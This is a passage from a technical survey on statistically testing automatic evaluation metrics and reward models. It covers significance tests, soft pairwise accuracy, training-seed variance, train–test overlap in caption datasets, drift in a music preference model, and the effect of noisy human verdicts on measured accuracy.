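which gives a p-value of about 0.49. Two equally accurate settings would produce a split at least this uneven about half the time. A split of 98 to 71, or a difference of 1.3 points, would have been enough for a p-value below 0.05. The result does not show that the text is useless, since the interval still allows for a gain of 1.7 points.

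McNemar's test assumes independent comparisons and works only for right-or-wrong verdicts. A permutation test also works for tau. In the version Deutsch and colleagues recommend, the analyst puts both metrics' scores on a common scale and swaps the two scores of each summary with a probability of one half. Repeating this many times shows how large a difference in correlation would arise if the metrics were interchangeable. When the test is applied to accuracy, a swap changes nothing where the two scores agree and reverses which one is right where they disagree, so the permutation test becomes an exact version of McNemar's.

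Some tests miss real differences that others detect. Deutsch and colleagues compared ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, with a damaged version that read only a random share of each summary's words. On SummEval, the permutation test detected the damage more often than the paired bootstrap did, at every level of damage. For system-level correlations, the bootstrap almost never detected it, and neither did Williams' test, a formula that researchers often use to compare translation metrics.

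### Correcting for many tests

Eight metrics form 28 pairs. If all eight were equally good and an analyst tested each pair at the 5% level, 1.4 of the tests would be significant on average. The simplest remedy, Bonferroni's correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so a p-value must be below 0.0018 to count as significant. Holm's procedure also keeps the chance of even one false finding below 5% but is less strict. It sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/28, the next with 0.05/27, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that is too large.

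Zhang and colleagues applied Holm's procedure to all the metrics they ranked on each captioning test set. On Polaris, 31 metrics form 465 pairs, so the smallest p-value had to be below 0.00011. A p-value counted directly from their 10,000 resamples could not be smaller than 0.0002, so they calculated p-values from the bootstrap standard error and a normal approximation instead. They then counted how many of the 28 pairs among the eight leading metrics each test set could separate:

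| Test set | Human scores | By tau, all captions | By tau, without the lowest human scores | By accuracy on two captions of one image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris | 26,122 | 12 | 13 | 0 |
| Spica | 15,238 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Nebula | 3,298 | 1 | 1 | not available |
| Flickr8k-Expert | 16,992 | 15 | 2 | 9 |
| Composite | 11,982 | 20 | 15 | not available |
| Flickr8k-CF | 47,830 | 12 | 16 | not available |

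On the same test sets, tau separated between 72% and 90% of all pairs of metrics, which is enough to distinguish good metrics from bad ones but often not enough to rank the best. A test set's size alone is a poor guide to how well it separates metrics. Polaris has more than 26,000 ratings, but they yield only 539 usable comparisons between two captions of the same image, compared with 14,605 for Flickr8k-Expert. Many of the other Polaris ratings are repeated ratings of the same caption or are for captions with the lowest score.

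Tau did not reliably separate three trained metrics, Polos, DENEB and Pearl, on the newer test sets Polaris, Spica and Nebula. Only one of the nine pairwise differences was significant, and the order changed from one set to the next. On the three older test sets, eight of the nine differences were significant and the order was always Pearl, DENEB, Polos. A developer who had used only the newer sets could have reported any of the three metrics as the best.

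### Soft pairwise accuracy

A test set separates metrics better if the measure of agreement discards less information. Thompson and colleagues replace pairwise accuracy with "soft pairwise accuracy", a confidence-based measure that gives partial credit for each pair of systems.

For systems i and j, a permutation test first asks how surprising the difference in human scores would be if the systems were equally good. It swaps the two systems' scores at random for each text and counts how often the resulting difference in favour of i is at least as large as the real one. This share is the p-value p_h. It is near 0 if people clearly preferred i, near 1 if they clearly preferred j, and near 0.5 if they could not tell the systems apart. The same test on the metric's scores gives p_m. The credit for the two systems is

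1 − |p_h − p_m|,

and soft pairwise accuracy is the average credit over all pairs of systems. Rounding both p-values to 0 or 1 before subtracting turns it back into ordinary pairwise accuracy.

| Human p-value | Metric p-value | Ordinary credit | Soft credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 0.49 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 0.49 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.52 |

The p-values in the third row are 0.49 and 0.51, so neither the human judgments nor the metric scores separate the systems. Ordinary pairwise accuracy still counts this as a complete failure, although a slightly different sample of texts could change it to a complete success.

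Thompson and colleagues tested the stability of metric rankings on six data sets from the 2022 and 2023 translation competitions. They repeatedly removed some of the translation systems and compared the new ranking of the metrics with the original. In every data set, the ranking changed less under soft pairwise accuracy than under ordinary pairwise accuracy. When they reduced the number of texts instead, soft pairwise accuracy gave narrower confidence intervals for the two leading metrics they examined. For English–German in 2022, 163 of the 210 pairs of metrics differed significantly under soft pairwise accuracy, compared with 108 under ordinary pairwise accuracy.

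The stability of soft pairwise accuracy does not prove that it ranks metrics correctly, since nobody knows the true ranking. The credit it gives a metric also depends on how many texts people judged. As that number grows, the p-values for any two systems that really differ move towards 0 or 1, and soft pairwise accuracy approaches ordinary pairwise accuracy, so values from data sets of different sizes are hard to compare.

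Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, report that a newer measure separates translation metrics even better and ranks them more stably. For each pair of systems, it computes the linear correlation between the differences in their human scores on each text and the differences in their metric scores, then squares it. The average over all pairs estimates the share of human judgments that a metric could save when analysts combine it with a smaller human sample. A value of 0.4 means about 40% fewer judgments for the same precision. But squaring removes the sign, so a metric that ranks every output backwards could get a high value. Such a metric can still save human judgments, because analysts can detect the reversal from the human sample, but it would be useless on its own.

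### Variation between training runs

All of these methods resample the comparisons, systems or annotators, but they use the same trained network for every resample. Training the network again with a different random seed changes its starting parameters and the order of the training data, which produces a different score. Resampling the test data cannot measure how much the score would differ.

Zhang and colleagues found that tau on Flickr8k-Expert differed by up to 0.05 between successive stages of a single training run of Pearl, more than many of the gaps between leading metrics. They therefore trained each learned metric three times and averaged the results. Kim and colleagues trained TuneJury once with each of six combinations of inputs that included audio, and got accuracies between 0.695 and 0.708. They warn that another seed could change the ranking of the combinations.

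Research on language models has run into the same problem. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that variation between runs of one training recipe was roughly twice as large as the usual error bar implied. In *Why2Speak* (2026), three runs with the same training objective gave effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each was statistically significant within its run, so a researcher who had trained only once could have confidently reported an effect in either direction.

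Differences between runs on a test set do not always reflect real differences in quality. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained an image classifier 60,000 times with different seeds. The luckiest and unluckiest runs differed by 1.4 percentage points on the test set. Jordan then split the test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. Nearly all the variation came from which test images each network happened to get right, so choosing the best run would have gained almost nothing on new images.

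Jordan found real differences between runs when training was short or unstable, and when the test data came from a different distribution than the training data. Reward models often score data from a different distribution, because developers apply them to outputs from new systems. To check whether one run is really better, developers can use Jordan's method of choosing the best run on one half of the comparisons and measuring that run on the other half.

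Suppose the standard error from sampling comparisons is one percentage point and the true accuracies of different runs have a standard deviation of two points. A single run then estimates the training method's average accuracy with a standard error of about 2.2 points, and an unlimited test set would reduce this only to 2 points. Averaging three runs lowers the standard error to about 1.5 points. Three runs are still too few to estimate the standard deviation between runs well. If the runs' accuracies are normally distributed, the 95% interval for that standard deviation extends from about half the observed value to six times it.

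## Testing on comparisons, systems and data the score has not seen

A held-out set might contain new comparisons of outputs that are also in the training data, or it might come from other systems, other annotators and a later year. A set that shares more with the training data gives weaker evidence of how well the score will work in later use.

| What is new in the test | What it may still share with training | What a good tau or accuracy supports |
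|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | The outputs | Ranking outputs that are already in the data |
| Outputs | Prompts, systems, annotators | Scoring more outputs for the same prompts |
| Prompts | Systems, annotators | Scoring the same systems on new requests of the same kind |
| Generating systems | Annotators, way of collecting judgments | Scoring a new system that resembles the ones tested |
| Data set and annotators | The generation of systems in use | Predicting the preferences of more than one group of people |
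| Dates | Whatever has not changed since training | Using the score on current outputs |

The order is approximate, because a new data set can reuse old prompts or even old outputs.

Randomly splitting a file of comparisons often tests the score only on new comparisons of outputs it has already seen. Suppose each output appears in four comparisons and a developer puts a random tenth of the comparisons in the test set. An output in a test comparison is missing from the training data only if its other three comparisons also landed in the test set, which happens about one time in a thousand. To hold out outputs, the developer has to first divide them into training and test groups, then drop every comparison between the two groups. The same applies to prompts and systems.

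A narrow interval shows that the result is precise for the row the test belongs to, but it doesn't qualify the test for a lower row. The relevant sample size can also differ between rows. For example, 10,000 comparisons involving three new systems are still a sample of only three new systems.

### Why resampling cannot replace new data

A bootstrap resample contains only comparisons already in the test set. Resampling can repeat some and omit others, but it cannot add a system, language or style of music that the test set lacks.

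TuneJury, the score for generated music, shows how large the resulting error can be. Kim and colleagues tested it on comparisons from Music Arena, a public site where listeners vote. On 1,340 comparisons from July 2025 to January 2026, all excluded from the training data, its accuracy was 0.719, with a textbook 95% interval of about 0.70 to 0.74. On 799 comparisons from February and March 2026, its accuracy was 0.537, with an interval of 0.50 to 0.57. Each interval describes its own months reasonably well, but the earlier one would have been a badly wrong prediction of the later accuracy. More resamples, or more comparisons from 2025, would have made that prediction look more certain without correcting it.

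A little algebra shows what a test set leaves open. If a share w of future comparisons is of a kind the test set lacks, then

future accuracy = (1 − w) × accuracy on the known kind + w × accuracy on the new kind.

If 30% of future comparisons are of a new kind and the score's accuracy on the old kind is 0.72, its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.80. Narrowing that range requires either human judgments on the new kind of comparison or an argument that the new kind resembles the old.

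### TuneJury and its four sources

Kim and colleagues combined four public collections of human judgments, which gave them about 17,500 training comparisons. On 2,035 held-out comparisons from the same collections, TuneJury's accuracy was 0.709. They then retrained it four times, leaving out a different collection each time:

| Collection | Judges | Training comparisons | Test comparisons | Accuracy, trained on all four | Accuracy, trained without this one |
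|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | Crowdworkers | 12,480 | 1,560 | 0.674 | 0.625 |
| MusicPrefs | Crowdworkers | 2,012 | 206 | 0.718 | 0.689 |
| Music Arena | Visitors to the site | 571 | 20 | 0.800 | 0.750 |
| SongEval | Professional musicians | 2,491 | 249 | 0.908 | 0.815 |

Accuracy fell in every row, as expected when the test moves from new comparisons in a familiar collection to an unfamiliar collection. But only the falls on AIME and SongEval are clearly larger than sampling error, and the fall on Music Arena amounts to a single comparison. Each version was trained only once, so some of the differences may be due to the random seed.

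The fall on AIME could come from testing on unfamiliar data or from training on less data, since leaving AIME out removes 71% of the training comparisons. Training a version on a random 29% of all the comparisons would help to separate the two causes, because it would remove as much data but still include some AIME comparisons.

The AIME result also shows that which score looks best can depend on the kind of held-out data. TuneJury's accuracy of 0.674 beat those of four other automatic music scores, which ranged from 0.610 to 0.653 on the same comparisons, but none of the four had trained on AIME. The version of TuneJury that had not trained on AIME either reached 0.625, within the range of the others. Kim and colleagues therefore call the AIME result a sanity check and do not claim it shows that TuneJury is better.

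For a fairer comparison, Kim and colleagues used outside benchmarks, after checking that three of them shared no audio files, prompts or file identifiers with the training pool. On one of these, a set of 500 comparisons called CMI-Pref, TuneJury's accuracy was 0.714, about the same as on its own held-out data. All 1,340 comparisons in the Music Arena part of the benchmark were in the pool they had collected, so they removed them, which left only 20 Music Arena comparisons without ties in their own test set.

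### Comparisons chosen for large rating gaps

SongEval's accuracy of 0.908 is far above the others, and much of the gap comes from how Kim and colleagues made the comparisons. Musicians rated songs individually on five aspects. Kim and colleagues then paired songs at random and kept the pairs whose average ratings differed by at least 0.5. They assigned each song to training or testing and dropped pairs with one song in each, so the test songs were new to the score.

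Requiring a large gap makes a test easier in two ways. It removes the close calls, on which any score does worst. It also removes most of the comparisons in which noisy ratings could have produced the wrong human verdict, so fewer correct predictions count as errors. TuneJury's largest margin was 10.0 on SongEval, 4.7 on AIME and 2.4 on Music Arena, which is consistent with SongEval containing much clearer differences.

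As a result, a score trained without SongEval was more accurate on SongEval (0.815) than the full version was on AIME (0.674), the source of most of its training data. Accuracies on different test sets therefore cannot show how well a score works on unfamiliar data. That requires comparing accuracies on the same test set with and without related training data, as in each row of the table.

SongEval's easy comparisons also raise the overall accuracy. They make up 12% of the 2,035 test comparisons, and without them accuracy falls from 0.709 to 0.681. Training on SongEval may have made TuneJury somewhat worse on other data. When Kim and colleagues left it out of training, the rank correlation between TuneJury's scores and people's ratings of musical quality rose from 0.61 to 0.63 on one outside benchmark and from 0.67 to 0.72 on another.

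### Music systems that appeared after training

TuneJury did well on an outside data set, but its agreement with human preferences still fell in February 2026. The 11 systems on the site in those two months included four that were not in its training data. CMI-RM, a rival score trained on other data, fell almost as far, from 0.734 to 0.561, so the cause was not specific to TuneJury.

Part of the problem was that TuneJury was biased towards some systems and against others. When listeners voted against a clip from ACE-Step, one of the new systems, TuneJury still scored that clip higher 74% of the time. When listeners preferred a clip from MusicGen-medium, TuneJury scored the other clip higher 84% of the time.

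Kim and colleagues correct such biases with a method they call anchor calibration. They leave the network alone and estimate one number for each system, its offset b:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid((s(A) − b_A) − (s(B) − b_B)),

where b_A is the offset of the system that made A. If TuneJury gives a system's clips 0.8 points too much, the offset should come out near 0.8. A clip from that system with a score of 1.0 then counts as 0.2 and loses to a rival's clip with a score of 0.5. Adding the same amount to every offset would change nothing, so they fix the offset of one familiar system, the anchor, at 0. They choose the other offsets to make a small number of new human judgments as probable as possible, with a penalty that keeps the offsets small when there is little evidence.

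They tried this on the 598 comparisons from February and March that involved at least one familiar system, using half to estimate the offsets and half to test them. Accuracy was 0.551 without offsets. It rose to 0.570 with 10 new judgments, 0.581 with 30, and about 0.60 with 100. Training a network from scratch on 571 older Music Arena comparisons and 250 new ones reached only 0.570.

The offsets were much less useful a month later. On 397 comparisons from April 2026, TuneJury had an accuracy of 0.640 without correction. Offsets estimated from 30 judgments from February and March lowered this to 0.611, while offsets from all 598 gave 0.642. Estimating offsets from April's own comparisons did not help either. Kim and colleagues conclude that the method repairs errors about particular systems but does not replace regular updating. The method also subtracts the same amount from every clip a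 system produces, so it cannot change their order or help pick the best one.

TuneJury did better on the April comparisons than on those from February and March, even though April was later. The date matters mainly because it affects which systems are in the test. Kim and colleagues also argue that the later comparisons were inherently harder, citing a fall in TuneJury's average margin from 1.15 on its own test set to 0.65 in February and March. Those averages exaggerate the change because the test set includes SongEval's very wide margins. The median fell less, from 0.73 to 0.50.

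### Duplicates between collections

A test set that seems new can also overlap with the data used to train a score. Zhang and colleagues checked for overlap among Polaris, Nebula and Spica, three collections of human ratings of image captions used to train the metrics Polos, DENEB and Pearl, respectively. They matched images by their decoded pixels and captions by their exact text because file names differed between the collections.

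They found that 68.4% of the ratings in the Polaris test set were for captions that also appeared in the Spica training set, and 50.2% were for captions in the Nebula training set. The Polaris training set, in turn, contained 43.3% of Spica's test ratings and 24.4% of Nebula's test captions. The duplicates nearly always had the same human ratings in both places, so the training data from one collection included the answers to much of another's test. Within each collection, at most 2.2% of the test set overlapped with the training set, so the problem arose only when a metric was trained on one collection and tested on another.

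Only 32% of the distinct captions in the Polaris test set were in the Spica training set, but these were the captions that several people had rated. They therefore made up a larger share of the ratings, and tau is computed over ratings.

Overlap between training and test data does not prove that a metric benefited from it. One way to check is to remove the duplicates from the training data, retrain the metric and see whether tau falls. Pearl's tau on Polaris, multiplied by 100, fell from 61.32 to 57.61. But Pearl also lost 13.7% of its training data, which might have weakened it in general.

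Zhang and colleagues therefore divided the test ratings into groups and compared the two versions of Pearl within each, averaging three training runs:

| Polaris test ratings | Number | Gain from training with the duplicates | Gain, leaving out the lowest ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image and caption in Spica's training set | 17,856 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Only the image in it | 5,987 | 0.1 | 2.6 |
| Neither in it | 2,279 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

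A general loss of quality should affect all the groups, whereas memorised answers help only with the duplicates. Subtracting the gain on unseen images from the gain on duplicates leaves 5.24 points, with a 95% interval of 4.08 to 6.42. As a further control, the researchers removed the same number of similar ratings that were not duplicated anywhere, and this version of Pearl kept its advantage on the duplicates.

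The gain of 0.1 for familiar images with new captions is only weak evidence that sharing images is harmless, because most ratings in that group are at the lowest level. Most pairs of observations are therefore tied, and the rest are easy to order. Without the lowest ratings, the gain is close to the one for unseen images, but the confidence interval is wide enough to allow an effect of a few points.

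Memorisation also increased with repetition, as expected. After one pass over the training data, the version of Pearl with duplicates led by 2.5 points on the duplicated ratings. The lead grew to 10.4 points with further passes, while the two versions stayed level with each other on everything else. From the overall tau alone, the metric would have appeared to keep improving.

DENEB hardly benefited from duplicates. Half of the Polaris test ratings had duplicates in its training set, but the gain specific to duplicates was 0.33 points, with an interval of −0.10 to 0.76. One likely reason is that Nebula stores one average rating per caption, so DENEB was trained on each duplicated caption once per pass, while Spica has a separate entry for each rating, so Pearl was trained on each one 6.4 times per pass on average.

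### Cross-fitting

Retraining with and without duplicates is expensive, and it changes the amount of training data. Zhang and colleagues also used cross-fitting, which avoids the second problem:

1. Divide the images in the training set into five equal groups.
2. Train five models, each on four of the groups.
3. For each duplicated test caption, find the one model that did not train on its image and the four that did.
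4. Compute tau over the duplicated captions using the scores from the models that had not seen them. Then compute it for the models that had, one at a time, and average the results.

All five models have the same design and were trained on nearly the same amount of data, so the difference between the two values of tau measures the benefit of having seen the test captions. Step 4 keeps the four models' scores separate because averaging them would raise tau even without memorisation. As a check, the researchers applied the procedure to test images that none of the models had seen, and the difference was at most 0.4 points.

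| Model | Training set | Test set | Tau × 100, not seen | Tau × 100, seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | Spica | Polaris | 28.9 | 31.1 |
| Three-layer network | Spica | Polaris | 28.0 | 36.4 |
| Three-layer network | Nebula | Polaris | 27.4 | 30.6 |
| Ridge regression | Polaris | Nebula | 43.0 | 48.6 |
| Three-layer network | Polaris | Nebula | 41.6 | 63.0 |

Ridge regression, a linear model with little room to memorise, gained between 2 and 6 points, while the network gained up to 21. In the two settings where the table includes both models, the network appeared to be 5 and 14 points better on seen captions, but ridge regression was slightly ahead on unseen ones. Leakage can therefore reverse a ranking in favour of the model that memorises most, as well as inflate every result.

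A confidence interval does not reveal test-set contamination. Resampling images from a contaminated test set produces an interval around the inflated tau, and that interval can be as narrow as one around an uninflated tau.

According to Zhang and colleagues, each paper's results for its own new metric are sound because almost none of the paper's test data was in that metric's training set. The results for older metrics in the same tables are less reliable. Polos, a baseline on the Nebula test set, scores 1.7 points higher there when trained with the duplicates. Zhang and colleagues recommend ranking a learned metric on a test set only if the metric's training data contain none of that set, and they released lists of the duplicates so that others can remove them.

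A metric can also appear to have passed more independent tests than it has when overlapping data sets have different names. The Spica test set contains the individual ratings behind the averages in the Nebula test set, plus some further captions, so a metric that does well on both has passed closer to one independent test than two.

### Comparisons that follow from other comparisons

Sometimes the repetition occurs within a single collection. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists who had recently posted preprints to each rate five hypotheses that language models had generated from the research questions in their own papers. The team turned the ratings of novelty, feasibility and probability of being true into comparisons, then trained a reward model to predict which of two hypotheses a scientist would rate higher.

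Five hypotheses yield ten comparisons. If a scientist ranks them h1 to h5 without ties, the four comparisons between neighbours (h1 with h2, h2 with h3, and so on) determine the other six. For example, if h1 beats h2 and h2 beats h3, h1 also beats h3. When Bao and colleagues included such implied comparisons in the training data, training accuracy came close to 90% but test accuracy stayed below 60%. They therefore trained only on the four comparisons between neighbours.

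The six extra comparisons contain no new judgments, but they make each hypothesis appear four times instead of once or twice. The model can then learn that a particular text usually wins without learning what scientists value in it. InstructGPT's developers had a similar problem when they shuffled together all the comparisons from one labeller's ranking.

The gap between 90% training accuracy and 60% test accuracy shows overfitting, but it does not measure how much the extra comparisons lowered accuracy on new data. That loss may have been small, because in a separate test of several language models as starting points, the best one reached a test accuracy of about 61% without the extra comparisons.

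Implied comparisons would do more damage if a developer split all ten comparisons at random between training and test sets. The test set might contain h1 against h3 while the training set contained h1 against h2 and h2 against h3, so a model could get the test comparison right by memorising the other two. Keeping all of one scientist's comparisons on the same side of the split prevents this. Dropping the implied comparisons from a test set leaves only neighbours in the ranking, which tend to be the hardest to tell apart, so the test is harder than one with all ten comparisons, the opposite of what happened with SongEval.

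### Translation metrics in 2025 and 2026

The WMT competition for translation metrics provides a test in which almost everything is new at once. Lavie and colleagues ran the 2025 competition on 16 translation directions, with about 20 translation systems for each. Many of the directions were new to the competition. The organisers had deliberately chosen source texts that were hard to translate, and the segments were longer than before. Some of the competing metrics were neural networks trained on human ratings from earlier years. The following averages are for the 14 directions with human reference translations:

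| Metric | Basis of the score | Segments | Systems | Systems, without those likely tuned on metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | Similarity of meaning to the reference | 0.558 | 0.791 | 0.789 |
| chrF | Character sequences shared with the reference | 0.554 | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| COMET-22 | Training on human ratings | 0.539 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25 | Training on human ratings | 0.530 | 0.711 | 0.756 |
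| GPT-4.1 | Prompt asking for a rating | 0.489 | 0.849 | 0.840 |

The segment results are accuracies with tie calibration, and the system results are soft pairwise accuracies. On segments, simple metrics that compare a translation with a reference beat every trained metric, which had not happened in recent years. YiSi-1 and chrF do not learn from human ratings, so they cannot overfit to the systems, languages and annotators of past competitions.

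Lavie and colleagues call the result surprising and suggest possible causes: the difficult texts, the longer segments, the smaller number of segments and the wider range of languages. Because all of these changed together, the results cannot show which one mattered. The organisers tested some other explanations, mostly for the ranking of whole systems.

Replacing soft pairwise accuracy with ordinary pairwise accuracy made almost no difference. Removing translation systems whose developers had probably tuned them on automatic metrics raised COMET-22 from 0.709 to 0.770 and barely changed chrF, which closed about four fifths of the gap between them. Tuned systems may produce translations that a trained metric rates too highly, and its training data, which came from earlier years, would have lacked such translations. This does not explain the segment results, which the organisers did not recompute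 in the same way.

The simple metrics avoid one kind of dependence on old data, but another analysis shows that they need a good new reference for every text. It compared three translation directions in which human judges had ranked the reference translation well below the best systems with five in which they had ranked it first. Where the references were poor, the result for whole systems was 0.16 lower for YiSi-1 and 0.15 lower for chrF, but only 0.04 lower for COMET-22.

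Some systems translated into the wrong language or script, for example writing Serbian in Latin letters instead of Cyrillic. A second human annotator was much better than the metrics at identifying the disastrous Serbian translations. But chrF, which is not trained, was worse at it than the trained metric COMET-22, so trained metrics' trouble with unfamiliar errors does not fully explain the failures.

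The 2026 competition changed the population again, to 21 translation directions, 11 of them new, including English into Kazakh, Ladin and Northern Sámi (WMT, 2026). Under the task description, people produce references by correcting a machine translation instead of translating from scratch, or software generates and selects them. A corrected machine translation is likely to share wording with the system that produced the draft, which could give that system an unfair advantage under a metric like chrF. The success of simple metrics in 2025 is therefore weak evidence about how they would do under the 2026 rules. WMT also added a task in which a metric must identify translations with no errors, so that people can publish them without checking.

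### Choosing comparisons on which two scores disagree

All the tests so far use whatever comparisons a collection contains. To find out which of two scores is better, developers can instead choose the comparisons themselves. They run both scores on a large pool of unjudged outputs, find the comparisons where the two scores rate different outputs higher, and ask people to judge only those.

This saves judgments because, as in McNemar's test, only the disagreements affect the difference in accuracy. TuneJury with and without its text input disagreed on 8.3% of the test comparisons. At that rate, a developer would need people to judge about 1,200 randomly chosen comparisons to get 100 disagreements.

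If people judge a random sample of the disagreements and side with the first score in a share v of them, then

difference in accuracy = share of comparisons with a disagreement × (2v − 1).

For the two TuneJury settings, v is 89/169, and the formula gives the same 0.44 percentage points as the full test set did.

Developers can also pick only the strongest disagreements, where each score rates a different output higher by a wide margin. They first have to put the margins on a common scale, for example by ranking each score's margins from smallest to largest, because a one-point difference may mean more on one score than on another. In a strong disagreement, one of the scores is wrong by a wide margin, so each human judgment reveals a serious error. This works even when both scores do well on existing test sets, and the outputs can come from the newest systems, which old test sets don't cover.

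The drawback is that the chosen comparisons no longer represent ordinary use. The formula above fails for the strongest disagreements, because v may be quite different there than in milder ones. Such a test also can't give the overall accuracy of either score, because the two accuracies on the chosen comparisons always add up to 1. If one score is right 60% of the time, the other is right 40% of the time, however good both are elsewhere.

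The choice of source texts can also favour one of the metrics being tested. In the 2025 translation competition, people judged only the half of the source texts whose translations differed most from one another, which saved effort on near-identical translations. Lavie and colleagues measured those differences with chrF, one of the metrics in the competition. This may have helped chrF somewhat by leaving out texts whose translations it could hardly distinguish.

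When human judges see only the comparisons on which two scores disagree, the errors that both scores share are the hardest to find. If both scores favour long answers that people dislike, they agree on those comparisons, so the judges never see them. A random sample of comparisons from current systems would include some of them.

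## Reading tau and accuracy together when people disagree

All the tests so far treat the human verdict as the right answer. But people misread outputs, click the wrong button and have different tastes, so a score can count as wrong in a comparison where most people would have agreed with it. Purely random error is the simplest case to work out.

### Random errors in the verdicts

Suppose each comparison has a correct winner, such as the output that most people would prefer, and the recorded verdict names the other output with probability e. A score with a true accuracy of p matches the recorded verdict if both are right or both are wrong, so

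measured accuracy = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e,

2 × measured accuracy − 1 = (1 − 2e)(2p − 1).

If e is 0.2, the factor 1 − 2e is 0.6. A true accuracy of 0.85 corresponds to a tau of 2 × 0.85 − 1 = 0.70. Multiplying by 0.6 reduces tau to 0.42, which gives a measured accuracy of (1 + 0.42)/2 = 0.71.

When each side wins half the comparisons, 2 AUC − 1 shrinks by the same factor. Otherwise the factor is 1 − α − β, where α is the share of recorded wins for A that really belong to B, and β is the share of recorded wins for B that really belong to A. *Differentially Private AUC Computation in Vertical Federated Learning* (2022) uses this relation where data owners flip labels to protect privacy and a server then recovers the original AUC. Unequal win rates can make the shrinkage much worse. If A really won 90% of the comparisons and e is 0.2, most of the recorded wins for B are errors, and the factor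 falls from 0.6 to 0.28. This is another reason to assign the sides at random.

Random errors in the recorded verdicts also make the margins look less informative than they are. In the example with a true accuracy of 0.85, the score and the recorded verdict differ in 29% of comparisons, but in more than half of those the verdict is wrong and the score is right. The margins in these comparisons follow the same distribution as in the score's other correct choices. As a result, if q, the probability that a correct comparison has a larger margin than a wrong one, is truly 0.80, it is measured as only 0.61.

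A developer who knows the annotators' error rate, e, can undo the shrinkage it causes in measured accuracy by computing (measured accuracy − e)/(1 − 2e). The correction also widens the interval. With 1,000 comparisons and e = 0.20, a measured accuracy of 0.71 (interval 0.68 to 0.74) becomes a corrected accuracy of 0.85 (interval 0.80 to 0.90). The corrected interval doesn't include uncertainty about e. If e were really 0.15, the corrected accuracy would be 0.80, and if it were 0.25, it would be 0.92. Collecting more verdicts per comparison is safer. The majority of three annotators who each err 20% of the time errs about 10% of the time, which would raise the measured accuracy from 0.71 to 0.78 without any change to the score.

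### Agreement between people is not a ceiling

A score's measured accuracy can exceed the rate at which two people agree. Two annotators who each err independently 20% of the time agree in 68% of comparisons, because they are both right in 64% and both wrong in 4%. A perfect score would agree with either of them 80% of the time. The score with a true accuracy of 0.85 has a measured accuracy of 0.71, above the annotators' 68% agreement, even though it is wrong in 15% of comparisons.

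If two annotators have the same error rate and agree with probability g, then 2g − 1 = (1 − 2e)², and the expected accuracy of a perfect score is

(1 + √(2g − 1))/2.

Disagreement among raters also limits how high a correlation can go. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) compares a classifier's output with people's average rating of how safe a street looks. With 7.4 ratings per image, the averages have a reliability of about 0.54, which means the averages from two such groups of raters should correlate at roughly 0.54. The estimated ceiling for the classifier is the square root of the reliability, 0.737. The classifier's correlation was 0.262, about 35% of the ceiling, so noisy ratings explain only part of its poor result.

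### When disagreement gathers in close comparisons

People disagree more when two outputs are similar in quality. The minority in those comparisons may not be making errors, since a 60–40 split can reflect real differences in taste. The formula for measured accuracy still works if the correct winner means the majority's choice and e is the minority's share, but e varies from one comparison to the next.

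In an invented example, half the comparisons are clear and half are close. A score has a true accuracy of 0.98 on the clear ones, where its margins are wide, and 0.72 on the close ones, where its margins are narrow. That makes 0.85 overall, with a true q of 0.75. The verdicts are wrong 20% of the time on average, either at the same rate everywhere or in 5% of the clear comparisons and 35% of the close ones:

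| | Errors spread evenly | Errors mostly in close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Measured accuracy | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Measured q | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Agreement between two annotators | 68% | 72.5% |
| Accuracy of a perfect score | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Ceiling calculated from the agreement | 0.80 | 0.84 |

When the errors are concentrated in close comparisons, they barely affect q, because the false errors have narrow margins like the real ones. But as the last row shows, agreement is higher for the same average error rate, so the square-root formula overestimates the ceiling.

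Uneven errors can also reverse the ranking of two scores. Suppose a second score is right in 90% of the clear comparisons and 82% of the close ones. Its true accuracy of 0.86 is slightly better than the first score's, but its measured accuracy is lower, at 0.73 compared with 0.75, because its advantage is in the close comparisons, where the verdicts are least reliable. Evenly spread errors would preserve the order, apart from sampling variation.

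*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that, under one model of noise that varies between items, maximising the AUC on noisy labels also maximises the AUC on clean labels as the data grow. The paper finds no such guarantee in general for the balanced error, which equals 1 − accuracy when the classes are equal in size. The AUC result concerns finding the best possible score, so it does not guarantee that noisy verdicts will put two imperfect scores in the right order.

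### Measured human references

A human reference is the result obtained when another person's judgments replace the automatic score. Kim and colleagues measured one for TuneJury. Two of them independently judged the same 30 comparisons from the Music Arena site without seeing the listeners' votes. One agreed with the votes on 19 comparisons (63%, Wilson interval 46% to 78%) and the other on 21 (70%, Wilson interval 52% to 83%). TuneJury's accuracy on all 1,340 comparisons in that benchmark was 72%, which they describe as on par with the two human judges. They warn that 30 comparisons are too few to establish a precise ceiling.

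The two authors agreed with each other on 26 of the 30, more often than either agreed with the votes. If all the errors were independent, these figures would mean that a perfect score matches the votes about 69% of the time, less often than TuneJury did. Chance could easily produce this contradiction in such a small sample. The two authors, who work on the same project, may also share tastes that visitors to the site do not, in which case their agreement is weak evidence of how noisy the votes are.

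Zhang and colleagues calculated a human reference for image captions from much more data. For each rating of a caption, they treated the average of that caption's other ratings as a metric's score, then computed tau without the lowest-rated captions. Multiplied by 100, the human reference was 31.1 on the Polaris test set and 30.2 on Spica. Most metrics were significantly below it, but three vision-language models that were given human-written captions for comparison were significantly above it on both sets. The best of them exceeded it by 2.4 points on Polaris (95% interval 1.3 to 3.5) and by 3.7 on Spica (2.2 to 5.3). On Flickr8k-Expert, where the reference was 52.5, no metric was significantly above it.

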